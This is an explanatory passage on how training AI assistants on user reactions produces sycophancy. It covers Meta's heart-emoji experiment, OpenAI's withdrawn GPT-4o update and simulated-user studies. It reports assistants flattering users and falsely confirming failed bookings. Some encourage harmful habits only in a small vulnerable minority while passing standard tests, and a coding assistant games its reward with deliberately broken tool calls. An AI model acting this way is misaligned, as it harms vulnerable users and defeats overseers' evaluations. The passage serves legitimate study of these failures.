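Han and colleagues at Meta tried reaction training on the deployed Meta AI chatbot. They used the heart emoji that people can leave on a reply, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. The reward model learned from a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, but none of those versions had been directly optimized for hearts.

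The researchers then trained three assistants that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each assistant answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
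| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The assistant trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with a farewell. Both assistants trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

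However, the farewells probably explain little of the gain. Per million replies, a 28% rise means about 280 extra hearts, and about 20,800 more replies contained "bye". If such replies still earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. The rest more likely came from the more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues consider the main change.

A cheerful tone may be harmless, but the reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. This would work like the limits on harm in feeds, but they left testing it to future work.

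### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A more serious case in a deployed assistant came when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, completing the release on Friday, April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user "sycophancy". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

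The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

That can happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.6 from the primary reward and 0.3 from predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.6. If thumbs have no weight, the honest reply wins. If they have a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.75 for the honest reply and 0.80 for the flattering one. The flattering reply wins at any weight above one third.

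Thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery they caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company says each change had looked beneficial by itself. It calls this explanation an early assessment.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval, its flattery would look like an improvement in a trial that measured approval. A search engine has the same weakness if it uses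 clicks both to train a ranker and to decide whether to launch it.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Long-term satisfaction covers more of what people care about, but a system given this broader objective might raise satisfaction by changing what people want.

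The problem continued after the update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had another language model rate how much GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2 agreed with users and flattered them. Both ratings indicated sycophancy on average across 30 tasks, but it did not increase substantially over time.

### Later evidence from deployed assistants

Meta later reported using reactions more cautiously in the AI characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions released from August 2024 to April 2025 with the explicit aim of increasing engagement. In week-long trials, seven of the eight increased both how often people engaged and how much they engaged when they did. The largest increase in the second measure was 19.4%.

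Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any release, but one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. Engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and Meta's team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

Nie and colleagues concluded that models of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the reward model came to score long answers above questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Some kinds of conversation drew more positive reactions than others, so the model could predict reactions well by detecting romantic role-play instead of assessing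 the reply's quality. Meta kept paid annotators' preferences as the main reward and used predicted reactions only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

This removed one way reactions could distort the assistant, but engagement remained the goal. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and engagement in live trials was the main measure of a version's success. Neither measure would show whether talking longer left people better off.

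User ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, suggest that what people approve of can differ from what benefits them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case, in which the conversation could give someone false beliefs, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

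In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when Claude wrote the message would not have recorded that regret.

The study is observational and doesn't show that thumbs-up data caused Claude's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also note that people may simply want to defer to an assistant. But the study suggests that a company training on such ratings would reward some of these conversations. Paid or automated judgement doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more worrying ones.

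### Simulated users who can be swayed

An experiment that deliberately trained an assistant to exploit vulnerable people would be unethical, so Williams and colleagues used simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They repeatedly trained the assistant on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, in four settings:

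- **Therapy:** users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage it.
- **Booking:** a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the assistant learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** the assistant learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

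These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the rewarded conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Keeping conversations short did little to prevent these behaviours, because flattery and false assurances can win approval immediately.

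In those tests, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test with most users giving sensible feedback and a minority who could be persuaded to approve of harmful advice. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

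The descriptions made this easier by presenting such users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers report that the result also held when the model wasn't given that information. They argue that the risk is real even if only a small minority of people give feedback like that in their simulation. That is fair, but simulated users can't show how often real people would approve of such replies or act on them.

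Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The second remedy used a language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the assistant could still learn from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then began to talk people out of booking, which a filter is less likely to flag as harmful. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

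In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that the result depends heavily on the setting. They trained 11 models in versions of three of these settings with simulated users, half of whom could be swayed. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more in advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

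To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy. Telling the assistant it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at picking up on hints, such as a tone that suggests the user wants approval.

The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues selected the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce only what a model already tended to write. Safety training makes harmful replies rarer at the start, which may be why it gave some protection. When the researchers trained two models that had no safety training, both became about as harmful in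 therapy as the smallest chat models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading assistants.

### Flattery that comes from earlier training

Sycophancy also has sources other than user reactions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models whose developers had published a version after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the versions fine-tuned only on example replies scored at least 92% as high as the versions that had also learned from preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

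In one model family, OLMo 3, the largest rise in mirroring users' opinions came after preference training, during a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The rate rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

The earlier disagreement about causes may come partly from the tests. Some tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count doesn't separate how strongly the objection moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer, and that later training changes the firmness much more than the effect of the objection.

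These findings are consistent with OpenAI's account. The open models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, while OpenAI added live users' reactions to the rewards it already used in training. Reactions could therefore make a model more sycophantic even if most of its sycophancy came from earlier training. But a company that stopped using reactions would still have to check its example replies for flattery.

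### Speed, range and auditing compared with search

Search engines and chat assistants can both get feedback quickly, but an assistant may get much less of it. On Baidu, 1,000 displayed results drew about 84 clicks, while 1,000 messages from Meta AI drew about one heart. Retraining a language model also takes longer than updating a table of clicks, though the gap has narrowed. Cursor, which makes programming tools, retrains its coding assistant Composer on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a 2.28% rise in edits that users kept and a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages in live tests.

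Composer's rewards also led to behaviour that a ranker cannot produce. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the assistant called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch because they are trying to get work done. That applies when users can see that the work has failed, which those in the simulated booking test could not.

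Giving an assistant more tools widens the range further. Meta's characters can add a picture to a conversation on their own, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with much of a 2.1% gain in engagement.

A chat assistant is mostly harder to audit than a search engine. Anyone can check an image search by typing a query and counting who appears in the pictures, but an assistant's reply can depend on the whole conversation and on what the system has stored about the user. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice to 80% of a vulnerable 2% of users and to nobody else. Only 1.6% of all users get harmful advice, and a test whose prompts contain no signs of vulnerability would find none.

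In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model trained with 2% of users open to influence scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing in safety examples improved such scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour. The model's written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so it didn't reliably expose the problem either. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test predicted this reliably only in the advice setting.

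Checking a model's training conversations works better when the harm is obvious, but only the company can see them. Outsiders can instead study how an assistant affects volunteers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India that measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed.

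Researchers can download an open language model, train it on different rewards and compare the results, which nobody outside Google can do with its ranker. A realistic test would still require real users' reactions, and the companies that run the assistants hold most of those.
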